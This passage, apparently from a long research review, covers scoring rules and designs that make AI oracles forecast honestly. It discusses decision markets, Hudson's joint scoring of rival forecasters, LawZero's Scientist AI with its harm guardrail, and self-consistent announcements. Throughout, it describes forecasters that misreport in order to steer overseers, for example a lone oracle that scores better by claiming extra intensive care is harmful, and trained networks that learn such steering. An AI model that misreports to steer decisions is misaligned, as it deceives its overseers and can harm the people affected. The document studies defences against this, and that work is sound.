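Suppose the verdict can change the payment by $100, honesty has an advantage of $8, and the adviser has a $3 outside interest in the decision. With leakage of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 3 + 10 = 13, which is more than 8, so the guarantee fails. Doubling all the payments doesn't help, because 16 is still less than 3 + 20. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interests, but they also increase the reward for influencing the verdict. Cutting the leakage to 2 per cent restores the guarantee, because 8 is more than 3 + 4. Della Penna proves that the factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Half of the loss comes from advisers who manipulate the verdict with their own reports, and half from advisers who tell a biased judge what it tends to favour.

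This analysis starts from a scheme that already rewards honesty, so it complements the decision rules above. It also shows why it is risky to ask one AI model both to choose the action and to judge the outcome, even if the scoring rule is sound.

### Whether conditional markets show what an action causes

An honest conditional forecast can mislead an overseer who wants to know the effect of an action. Much of the debate about this concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. The price indicates how likely traders think the event is. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have a separate market for each possible action and refund all trades on the actions not taken. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

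In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that these markets estimate the wrong quantity. Dynomight imagines Tesla's board using two markets to decide whether to dismiss Elon Musk, one forecasting the share price if he goes and the other if he stays. A low price in the first market might mean that dismissing him would hurt the company, or that the board would dismiss him only if the company were already in trouble. The market estimates the probability of an outcome given that the action happens, but the board needs to know what effect the action would have. The two can differ. People with plenty of vitamin D live longer, for example, but vitamin D is not the main cause, since they also tend to be richer and thinner.

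Promising to follow the market doesn't necessarily remove the difference. Dynomight describes two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59 per cent probability, or always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund the trades on the other coin. If traders may find out what coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is the better purchase. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. The price of B can therefore exceed the price of A, although A is more likely to land heads.

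Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this if the organiser cancels all trades below some price. The argument resembles the one for full support. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same profit, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned the thought experiment into real markets, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Bailey revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the markets closed. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A, as predicted, but by the time the markets closed, the prices reflected what each coin would do.

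Dynomight then proposed a version in which the distortion can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The 1 and the 2 are equally likely to come first. If B is priced above A before either comes up, the organiser flips B unless a 2 comes first and reveals tails. The probability of flipping B is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that B is flipped and lands heads is 0.59. A contract on B is therefore worth 0.59/0.795, about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. If a 1 comes up first, the organiser flips B even though it is less likely than A to land heads.

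Hanson accepts both calculations but regards the flaw as minor. The distortion arises only if new information arrives after traders set the price and before somebody decides. The organiser can avoid it by announcing that a decision is coming just before making it, and by letting people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organiser can open a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins.

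A reader of Dynomight's post considered a single coin that the organiser will flip only if its price passes 50 cents. A trader who thinks heads has a 40 per cent chance might pay 45 cents, because a refund is likely unless other people discover that the coin is better than expected. The trader wouldn't push the price past 50 cents, since the organiser would then flip the coin whether or not anyone had learned anything. On this view, the prices of unlikely actions are unreliable, but the best action may still have the highest price. The daily draw shows that the best action can fail to have the highest price when information might arrive later.

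Dynomight is right that conditional forecasts don't generally measure effects, and Hanson has identified the main reason. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional forecasts and effects differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices do not include. This closely matches one of Boeken and colleagues' conditions for forecast-invariance, that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues instead that decision markets fail to estimate effects even without an outside influence such as a trick coin.

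An oracle's correct forecast can mislead an overseer who chooses between options using information the oracle lacks. Suppose a surgeon operates only on patients who look strong, and the oracle hasn't examined them. It may correctly forecast that 90 per cent of the patients who have the operation will survive. If the surgeon takes this as the chance for any patient and starts to operate on weaker ones, a smaller share will survive. The surgeon could avoid this mistake by giving the oracle all the relevant information before it forecasts, but much of a surgeon's judgement is hard to put into words.

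Random decisions avoid the problem without requiring this. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to choose the policy. Forecasts for that case measure the effects of the policies, because the coin is unconnected to anything else that affects the outcome. If the overseer also scores the oracle only in those episodes, the oracle can't influence which forecast is scored, which removes the temptation that Othman and Sandholm described. In their example, the overseer would take the worse action by chance in one episode in 72, lowering the average chance of success by about 0.0035, and would score the oracle in only one episode in 36.

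## Scoring two forecasters against each other

An overseer who consults one oracle pays for honest conditional forecasts, for example by sometimes taking a bad action on purpose or by giving the oracle a stake in the result. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto avoids both costs by adding a second oracle. Both oracles forecast the outcome of every action, and the overseer takes the action that looks best. Each forecaster then earns its own accuracy score minus its rival's. With n forecasters, the reward of forecaster i is

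s(pᵢ, y) − [sum of s(pⱼ, y) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1)

where pᵢ is its forecast for the action taken, y is the outcome, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The rewards always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only at another's expense.

### Why an easier outcome no longer pays

Suppose the chosen action succeeds with probability q, and the overseer uses the quadratic score. Forecaster 1 expects −(p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q), and its rival expects the same with p₂ in place of p₁. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

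(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Scoring an oracle against a rival cancels the term q(1 − q), which made predictable actions attractive to a lone oracle. A more predictable outcome now raises both scores equally. Boeken and colleagues remove the same term by estimating it from repeated cases, but a rival's score cancels it exactly after a single case.

The remaining formula rewards each forecaster for reducing its own error. It also rewards forecaster 1 for steering the overseer towards actions that its rival misjudges, but if the rival is honest and has the right beliefs, there is no error to exploit.

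In the earlier example, the two actions have chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25, and forecasts are scored with the logarithmic rule. For each action, the overseer believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. Hudson calls this an optimistic decision rule.

| Forecasts for the better action | Forecasts for the worse action | Action taken | Forecaster 1's expected reward | Forecaster 2's expected reward |
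|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | better | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | better | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | worse | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.25 | worse | −0.253 | +0.253 |

The lie that raised a lone oracle's score now fails, because the honest rival's forecast of 0.5 keeps the better action ranked first and the liar is scored on its forecast of 0.2. If both forecasters tell the lie, the overseer takes the worse action, but either forecaster could then earn 0.223 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating how good the worse action is fools the overseer but lowers the exaggerating forecaster's score.

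In Hudson's example of an intensive care unit, extra care would cut a patient's chance of dying from 90 to 20 per cent. Under the quadratic score, a lone oracle expects −0.09 without the extra care and −0.16 with it, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90 per cent. It therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely, so that the hospital withholds it. If an honest rival forecasts 20 per cent, the hospital gives the care, and an oracle that had claimed 95 per cent expects to score about 0.56 lower than the rival.

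### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the overseer takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every forecast for that action is honest. The overseer doesn't need exploration or a numerical utility function, only a consistent ranking of possible forecasts.

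The proof assumes at least two forecasters that all know the true probabilities, care only about their expected rewards and know how the overseer decides. It also assumes that they influence the outcome only by affecting which action the overseer chooses. A forecaster that could act on the world directly might gain by making its rival's forecast wrong.

Forecasts for actions that aren't taken don't affect the rewards, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their accuracy, but it does limit how wrong they can be. Suppose forecaster 2 gives the worse action a 0.01 chance of success. Forecaster 1 could report 0.51 for it, get the overseer to take it, and beat its rival by about 0.46, because 0.51 is much less wrong than 0.01 under the logarithmic score. In equilibrium, forecasts for the worse action must therefore lie between about 0.08 and 0.5. The quadratic score penalizes extreme errors less, so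 even a forecast of 0 could occur in equilibrium under it.

Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so the overseer doesn't have to say which are good. Another theorem shows that a symmetric rule that achieves these results for every overseer with consistent preferences must have Hudson's form, apart from a possible extra term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson infers that training is unlikely to produce incentives for honesty by accident. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric rules such as 2oF − o², which can also lead an overseer to the best action.

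When two oracles disagree, overseers may find it hard to believe only the more favourable forecast. Averaging the two forecasts also works, provided the overseer's preferences meet a mild condition that anyone who maximises average utility satisfies. With more forecasters, averaging can leave a shared lie in place. Suppose six forecasters all report 0 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse. If one of them switched to reporting 1 and 0, the averages would be 0.17 and 0.21, and the overseer would still take the worse action. More than one forecaster would have to change its report at the same time. One honest forecaster is enough if the overseer believes the most favourable forecast, or picks a forecaster at random and follows its advice.

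### Large menus and vague actions

A conditional forecast prevents steering only if it describes the action precisely. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, a diner asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster could lead them to choose a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Describing each action precisely prevents this, but the list of actions can become enormous.

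Hudson shows that the overseer can search such a list by repeatedly halving it. Suppose four treatments succeed 30, 50, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The overseer asks how likely success is if they go on to choose from the first two, and how likely it is if they choose from the last two. Forecasters who expect the next round to reveal the best treatment in each pair answer 50 and 60 per cent. The overseer keeps the second pair and asks the same question about each treatment in it. A list of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons. The diner could use the same method to choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish.

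A shortcut is to have a separate oracle, outside the competition, predict which action the overseer will finally choose. The two competitors then forecast the results of taking that action and of choosing from all the others. If the oracle names the treatment that works half the time, the competitors forecast a 60 per cent success rate for choosing from the others, and the overseer rejects the oracle's suggestion. The oracle's prediction comes true only if it names the best treatment, so a single comparison is enough. Both methods depend on the forecasters correctly working out what later rounds would reveal.

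### Randomising only among acceptable actions

Sometimes an overseer also needs accurate forecasts for actions they don't take, for instance to train another AI on the predicted results of its proposals. Chen and colleagues could get these from a single expert only by giving every action some chance of being taken, even disastrous ones. With competing forecasters, the overseer can limit the random choice to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth.

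Suppose three treatments succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.01. A hospital uses the one with the highest forecast in 98 per cent of cases, and in the rest it picks at random among treatments with a forecast of at least 0.4. This lowers the average chance of success by 0.0005 compared with always using the best one, and the hospital never uses the third treatment. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the forecasts for the first two are honest and the hospital chooses with the same probabilities as if it knew the truth. The forecasters can't gain by giving a good treatment a forecast below 0.4, since either could make it eligible again with an honest forecast and outscore the other.

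The proof requires that a more favourable forecast never rule out the action it describes, and that a less favourable one never rule out a different action. Changing the forecast for an action that stays ruled out must also leave the other actions' probabilities unchanged. The overseer doesn't have to divide scores by the chance of each action, which avoids the rare, very large penalties of Chen and colleagues' method. But the forecast for the second treatment counts in only one case in a hundred, so an oracle that learns from its rewards would still learn slowly about that treatment.

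An overseer could instead always take an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one. In theory, the only equilibrium is then for both forecasters to be honest about every action, and the overseer still takes the best one. In practice, any small error creates a disagreement, so the overseer would take actions that have nothing to do with their preferences.

### Training a network against itself

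Hudson tested the rule on small neural networks in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. Another network, generated at random, set the true probabilities. The simulated overseer had random preferences and could choose any action, but chose those that looked better more often. Hudson let the training gradient, the signal used to adjust a network, pass through the overseer's choice. The networks therefore learned directly how changing a forecast would change the action taken, which made steering as easy to learn as possible.

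Hudson compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In the "exact" form, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other form, Hudson got two slightly different forecasts from the same network by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and trained each forecast against the other.

The exact form works for a simple reason. If d(a) is the probability of action a, the network maximises the sum over all actions of

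d(a) × [own score for a − copy's score for a].

The copy makes the same forecasts, so every bracket is zero and changing the probabilities d(a) does not increase the reward. The network can increase its reward only by improving its forecasts.

| Training | Accuracy on the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Overseer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | rose the most | rose, then fell sharply | levelled off early, at a lower level |
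| Either form of competition | rose | rose | kept rising |

Without competition, steering was self-reinforcing. The worse the network's forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the overseer away from that action, and the less it gained by correcting the forecast. Someone who checked only the forecasts for actions the overseer took would have rated this network the most accurate.

A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two forms of competition with blocking the gradient through the overseer's choice, which resembles training on historical data. Blocking the gradient and exact competition gave much the same results, as the formula suggests they should. Competition with dropout removed the steering faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over blocking the gradient but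 not over exact competition. The reason is unclear. The 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that the overseer tried a wider range of actions, while the published version suggests that the more accurate forecast gained from having its action chosen.

The results changed little when Hudson used averaging, the quadratic score or more than two forecasters. They also held when the overseer considered only actions of above-median utility. This check is useful because the main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, which made them easier than the case the main theorem covers. The environment is still tiny, and the forecasters' only information was a short list of numbers.

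### When the forecasters know different things

The weakest part of the design is its assumption that the two forecasters share the same beliefs. If forecaster 2 knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every action, its logarithmic score is always −0.693. Subtracting a constant doesn't change forecaster 1's incentives, so they are the same as a lone oracle's. If the overseer averages the forecasts, an honest forecaster 1 gets the better action chosen and receives a net score of 0. If it instead reports 0.2 for that action, the averages are 0.35 for the better action and 0.375 for the worse, so the overseer takes the worse one and forecaster 1's net score is about 0.13. An optimistic overseer would do no better, because they would see 0.5 for both actions.

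Smaller gaps in knowledge also matter. A forecaster that can tell what its rival understands least gains by steering towards it. Hudson hopes that equally capable systems will rarely find this worth the risk, but regards that as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to work for very powerful systems.

Honest mistakes can also lead an overseer using the optimistic rule to choose the worse action. Suppose both forecasters know that one action has a 0.5 chance of success. Another has a true chance of 0.45, but each forecaster independently estimates it at either 0.35 or 0.55, with equal probability. The overseer takes the worse action whenever at least one forecaster says 0.55, which happens three times in four. An overseer who averaged the forecasts would take it only when both said 0.55, which happens one time in four. A careful forecaster should also consider what it can learn about its rival's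 forecast from the overseer's choice. It then does best to report the chance of success given that the overseer chooses the action, which may differ from its belief beforehand. Hudson searched at length for a rule that would handle private information and now doubts that one exists, but conjectures that repeated public forecasts could bring the forecasters' beliefs together.

Using two copies of one model removes most of this difficulty because they share the same information, but each copy must then treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will report whatever it reports expects a reward of zero for every possible forecast, so the scoring rule gives it no reason to be honest. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a trained model will treat the other copy's forecast as fixed.

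### Whether one forecaster would do as well

When Hudson published an early version of the rule, Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote *Decision Scoring Rules*, asked what it offered that simpler methods did not. In one simpler method, an overseer has one oracle recommend an action and rewards it according to the result, then uses an ordinary proper score to reward a second oracle for forecasting what that action will do. This also yields the best action and an honest forecast of its outcome, and the two oracles don't need the same beliefs.

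Hudson replied that rewarding results requires the overseer's utility function, and that if people could specify it properly, they could train an AI to maximise it and wouldn't need forecasts. Oesterheld answered that the overseer only has to value the one outcome that actually happens. Under the joint rule, the overseer must compare whole probability distributions, which are huge in realistic cases. Hudson thought it safer for people to look at the distributions and choose for themselves than to rely on a utility function. Oesterheld pointed out that a lone oracle can supply distributions too. People who judge by distributions also give oracles a reason to find actions that merely look good.

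Oesterheld later identified one definite advantage of the joint rule, though he didn't consider it very important. The rule works for overseers who don't maximise average utility, such as a hospital that would rather toss a coin between two patients than choose one outright.

Hudson's better argument, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is that rewarding an oracle for results can fail when the outcome changes what overseers want or are able to report. Competing forecasters, by contrast, gain nothing from a favourable verdict, and tampering that made the record easier to predict would help both equally. This is an advantage when the oracle is very capable, but it lasts only while the forecasters know the same things, a condition that Oesterheld's alternative doesn't require.

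### Deciding what the forecasts should cover

Researchers have since begun to study Oesterheld's point about huge distributions as a separate problem. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask how an overseer can get short forecasts that leave out nothing important. In their example, a company can keep its old software or install a new system.

| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
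|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the forecast lists all four outcomes separately, the old software is worth 7.6 on average and the new 7.45. If the forecast merges the two successes, and the company treats them as equally likely, the old software still wins, by 7.9 to 7.375. If it also merges the two failures, the new software wins by 7.75 to 7.4, because the forecast no longer shows the new software's greater risk of a major failure.

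Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward can reliably get a single oracle to choose the right level of detail, so they add a "second opinion". One oracle proposes a grouping of the outcomes and earns more for a simpler one. A second oracle may split the groups further, and if this changes the overseer's decision, it receives a large bonus taken from the first oracle's reward. The first oracle's best strategy is then to propose the simplest grouping for which further detail would not change the decision. The overseer can combine this with the joint rule to get both the grouping and the forecasts, but the proof again assumes shared beliefs.

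In one experiment, a model learned to reveal just enough of a handwritten digit for a judge to recognise it. After training, it revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98.5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, choose between two programs whose code Sonnet couldn't see. When asked plainly, Opus proposed nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that described the competitive scoring led to fewer tests and more correct decisions than non-technical prompts. When the researchers trained eight open-weight models with these rewards, six proposed fewer tests afterwards, and only one became significantly less accurate.

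These tasks are more realistic than the eight-action environment, but they test how well forecasters select information, not forecasts about actions that nobody takes. One model also played all the expert roles in each experiment, so the results don't show what happens when forecasters know different things. On the funding page of Principled Agents, the nonprofit that Hudson founded, former co-author Johannes Treutlein recommends testing new ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.

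## Predictors trained without feedback from their answers' effects

Competing forecasters are still scored on events that their own forecasts may have influenced. Developers could avoid this by training a predictor only on existing records, so that nothing its answers cause can affect its training. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is building a system of this kind called the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors.

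*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes the goal as a system that understands the world without preferring one outcome to another. The paper draws on the 2017 counterfactual oracle paper, and the Scientist AI is the main current descendant of that design.

Developers usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that both steps can give a system goals nobody intended. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, rewritten as records that each state either a fact somebody has measured, computed or proved, or that a particular source made a claim. If the internet filled with posts saying the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people who write such posts, not about the Earth. It must also estimate how likely each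 claim is to be true, and users would ask for that estimate.

### Asking what each answer would do

A predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers will often be wrong about people. If it accounts for those effects, it might choose a forecast because giving that forecast makes it come true. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore train it only on questions about how probable an event would be if the predictor gave a specified answer, q, even though it may in fact give another. The trainer repeats the question for other values of q.

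For the bank in the earlier example, the correct replies are 8.2 per cent if the announcement is 3 per cent, 60 if it is 60, and 94.6 if it is 100. Let r be the predictor's reply and f(q) the true probability after announcement q. The expected quadratic score is

−(r − f(q))² − f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The trainer chooses q, so the predictor can't change the second term and does best by replying r = f(q). An ordinary proper scoring rule works again as long as nobody acts on r itself.

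Under erasure, the oracle predicts what would happen if people heard no answer, whereas here it predicts what would happen if they heard an answer chosen by the trainer. Its predictions for all the answers the trainer could choose give the whole function f, including any self-consistent answers. These predictions exist even when there is no self-consistent answer, as in the Covid example.

These replies are harder to check than a counterfactual oracle's, which can be compared with a real outcome after each erased episode. A newspaper that announces a 10 per cent risk of a bank run never finds out what would have followed an announcement of 60 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest setting up toy situations in which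 forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. Nobody knows how well lessons from toy situations would apply to a real bank. Announcing random risk figures for real banks would give better evidence but also cause false alarms.

### Fixed records and a separate decision to publish

Bengio and colleagues turn the idea into a formal design. Training starts from a fixed dataset D of n records and a prior P₀, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before the predictor sees any data and favours those with short descriptions. Updating the prior on the records gives the posterior

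Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

the probability of statement y given x and the data. The predictor, Q, is a neural network that learns to approximate this posterior, and its training loss is zero only if it matches the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports the posterior without adjusting it for effect. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

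The design treats a released answer as an intervention, written do(answer = q). This matters because an announcement can also be evidence. If a well-informed oracle announces a 90 per cent risk of a bank run, listeners may infer that the bank has made bad loans. If somebody else sets the number to 90 per cent, it is not evidence about the loans, but it can still frighten depositors. The predictor must therefore update its estimates of the future, but not of the past, when it conditions on do(answer = 90%).

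A separate program, the scaffold, decides whether to release the predictor's answers, using rules that people have written and audited. Before releasing an answer, it gets two estimates from the predictor: the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released, and the probability if nothing is released. It withholds the answer if release would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. For example, if release would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. This check assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues accept that it needs separate analysis where silence is risky, as with an epidemic warning.

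### What consequence invariance rules out

Training has consequence invariance if no update depends on the effects that the predictor's released answers have on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning from those effects and some less obvious kinds of selection. Suppose developers released ten versions of a predictor and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true. They would favour versions that make their forecasts come true, even if they never changed a weight in response to an outcome. Under the LawZero design, developers must choose between versions using only the fixed data.

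People can add outcomes they observe later to the dataset and train a new predictor on it. If an oracle publishes a profit forecast of 6 for a company and the profit turns out to be 7.8, the next predictor can learn from both numbers. Since the record includes the forecast, the predictor can in principle separate the forecast's effect from the company's ordinary profit. A network that only corrects its forecasts towards public outcomes, as in the earlier example, has no such record.

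Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using a symmetry that swaps possible futures with equal prior probability and leaves the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way, so it can't favour one of those futures over another.

The main example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor announces a chance of an upward move between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could announce 75 per cent whenever the number is below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it is above 5. Every forecast would be correct, yet the number would drift to 5 and stay near it. But swapping up and down gives an equally likely world, so an invariant predictor that announces 75 per cent at 2 must announce 25 per cent at −2. The predictor that steers the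 number to 5 announces 75 per cent at both, so it isn't invariant.

A predictor that steers the number towards 0 passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues call invariant training a strong requirement that is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the simpler ban on feedback.

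### The safety bound

A ban on feedback doesn't by itself show that training will produce a safe predictor, since a dangerous one might arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues put a limit on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, the scaffold's check for harm, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to training loss. The bound is

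probability of a dangerous predictor at step t ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies a band's share of dangerous predictors. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

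The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so an average over the bands can't either. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small by considering only harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, each through 100 unsafe replies. For all of that harm to occur, the predictor would have to pass all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

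Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The example is still too reassuring, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If a single misconception about vulnerable users produced all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in a hundred had it, the share would be one in a hundred. They acknowledge that their estimate can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

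Consequence invariance supports the claim that C_bad is small, because training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It doesn't prove the claim, since something that training does reward could happen to correlate with danger. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

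The argument holds only if the ideal posterior is also safe behind the guardrail. It isn't enough for each answer to pass separately, because small risks can accumulate. If 100 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm and their effects added up, a risk of 1 per cent would rise to more than 99 per cent. The prior and the data must also be neutral, which requires that nobody selected records to steer what the predictor will later cause.

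A simpler result doesn't depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way, which are the only kind developers will ever have.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and hazards that don't appear in the data. They also leave two questions for later: whether agents built on the predictor are safe, and whether several predictors that influence one another are safe. The second question matters because two counterfactual oracles with separate erasure draws can undo each other's protection, and several Scientist AIs might have a similar problem.

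LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, and says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Nobody has shown that those conditions hold. A guardrail that withholds answers also makes the system less useful, however accurate the predictor is.

### Objections to a disinterested predictor

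A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, disputes the claim that such a system would be unaware of its own situation. The commenter thinks that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals. The 2026 design is consistent with the first point, since its predictor has to model the effects of its own answers. The reply to the second is that a harmful pattern of errors would have to be coordinated and therefore rare. That reply depends on R_shell, which has not been measured.

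A network might also represent something internally that it never reports. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, concedes that the Scientist AI doesn't fully solve it, and says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A second component, the explainer, partly addresses the problem by proposing intermediate statements in ordinary language. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, so people can inspect the steps behind a forecast, but knowledge that the network can't put into words would remain hidden.

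*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the answers themselves could be dangerous. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to block such answers, but it can do so only if the predictor detects the harm.

The same post argues, too strongly, that a system can't learn causes without acting, because data that merely show two things occurring together fit several causal explanations. Records of randomised trials already contain the results of other people's actions, and a commenter adds that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The objection is still partly right. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over both without seeking an experiment to decide between them. People, or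 a separate program, would have to choose the experiment.

Another worry is that an oracle is easy to turn into an agent. A program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and take the best one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agrees and says that LawZero intends to build agents this way after it builds the guardrail. The danger is that an effective search will find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly passes one in 10,000 harmful actions, a search through a million of them will find about 100 that pass. Bengio proposes having the predictor also estimate how reliable each forecast is, and rejecting actions whose forecasts are unreliable. This helps only if the reliability estimates are accurate.

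### Which self-consistent answer to publish

Even with a perfect predictor, the scaffold must still choose which answer to announce. In the bank example, an announcement of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would come true, and the predictor can report this without choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by a stated rule, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If a bank run counts as the harm, the scaffold would announce 10 per cent. The announcement would still steer the outcome, but towards an aim that people have chosen openly.

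Fornasiere and colleagues mention the rule of picking the answer that commits least about the future, regardless of consequences. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the scaffold would announce 60 per cent and make a run more likely than not. A rule that ignores consequences removes the system's discretion but can still cause a bad outcome.

If no answer is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the one that comes closest. This works badly in the Covid example. Announcing 50 per cent doesn't trigger distancing, so the wave comes and the forecast misses by 50 points. Any other announcement misses by more, so the scaffold would announce 50 per cent and nobody would prevent the wave. A counterfactual oracle's warning, by contrast, would lead officials to stop it. The scaffold could avoid this failure by putting harm prevention ahead of self-consistency.

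### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig proposes a rule for this step that leaves nothing to choose once the designers have adopted it. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities. People who read it may narrow it down to any smaller set C′, such as a single number, and act on that. Let f(C′) be the probability of the event when they do. The set is self-consistent in Heitzig's strong sense if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

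C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some part of the answer. The empty set counts as a part and stands for no answer, so C always includes the baseline.

Many sets may satisfy this condition, and Heitzig would report the smallest, which is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists, because enlarging a set can only add possible reactions. Unlike the 1954 result on public forecasts, this doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous.

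In Heitzig's start-up example, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, the calculation starts from the baseline of 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to about 0.31, so 0.31 joins the set. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together leads to 0.27, so both join too. The process keeps adding numbers and drifts down towards 0.1. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below 0.8, the point above which optimism sustains itself.

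Heitzig therefore also considers an even-handed rule, which reports the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single number. In his example, that set is the range from 0.10 to 0.90. The example assumes that people react to the midpoint of the reported range, and that a wider range pulls the outcome closer to 0.4. His formula gives the following chances for each answer.

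| Answer the founder and investors hear | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| Least set: 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.40 | about 22% |
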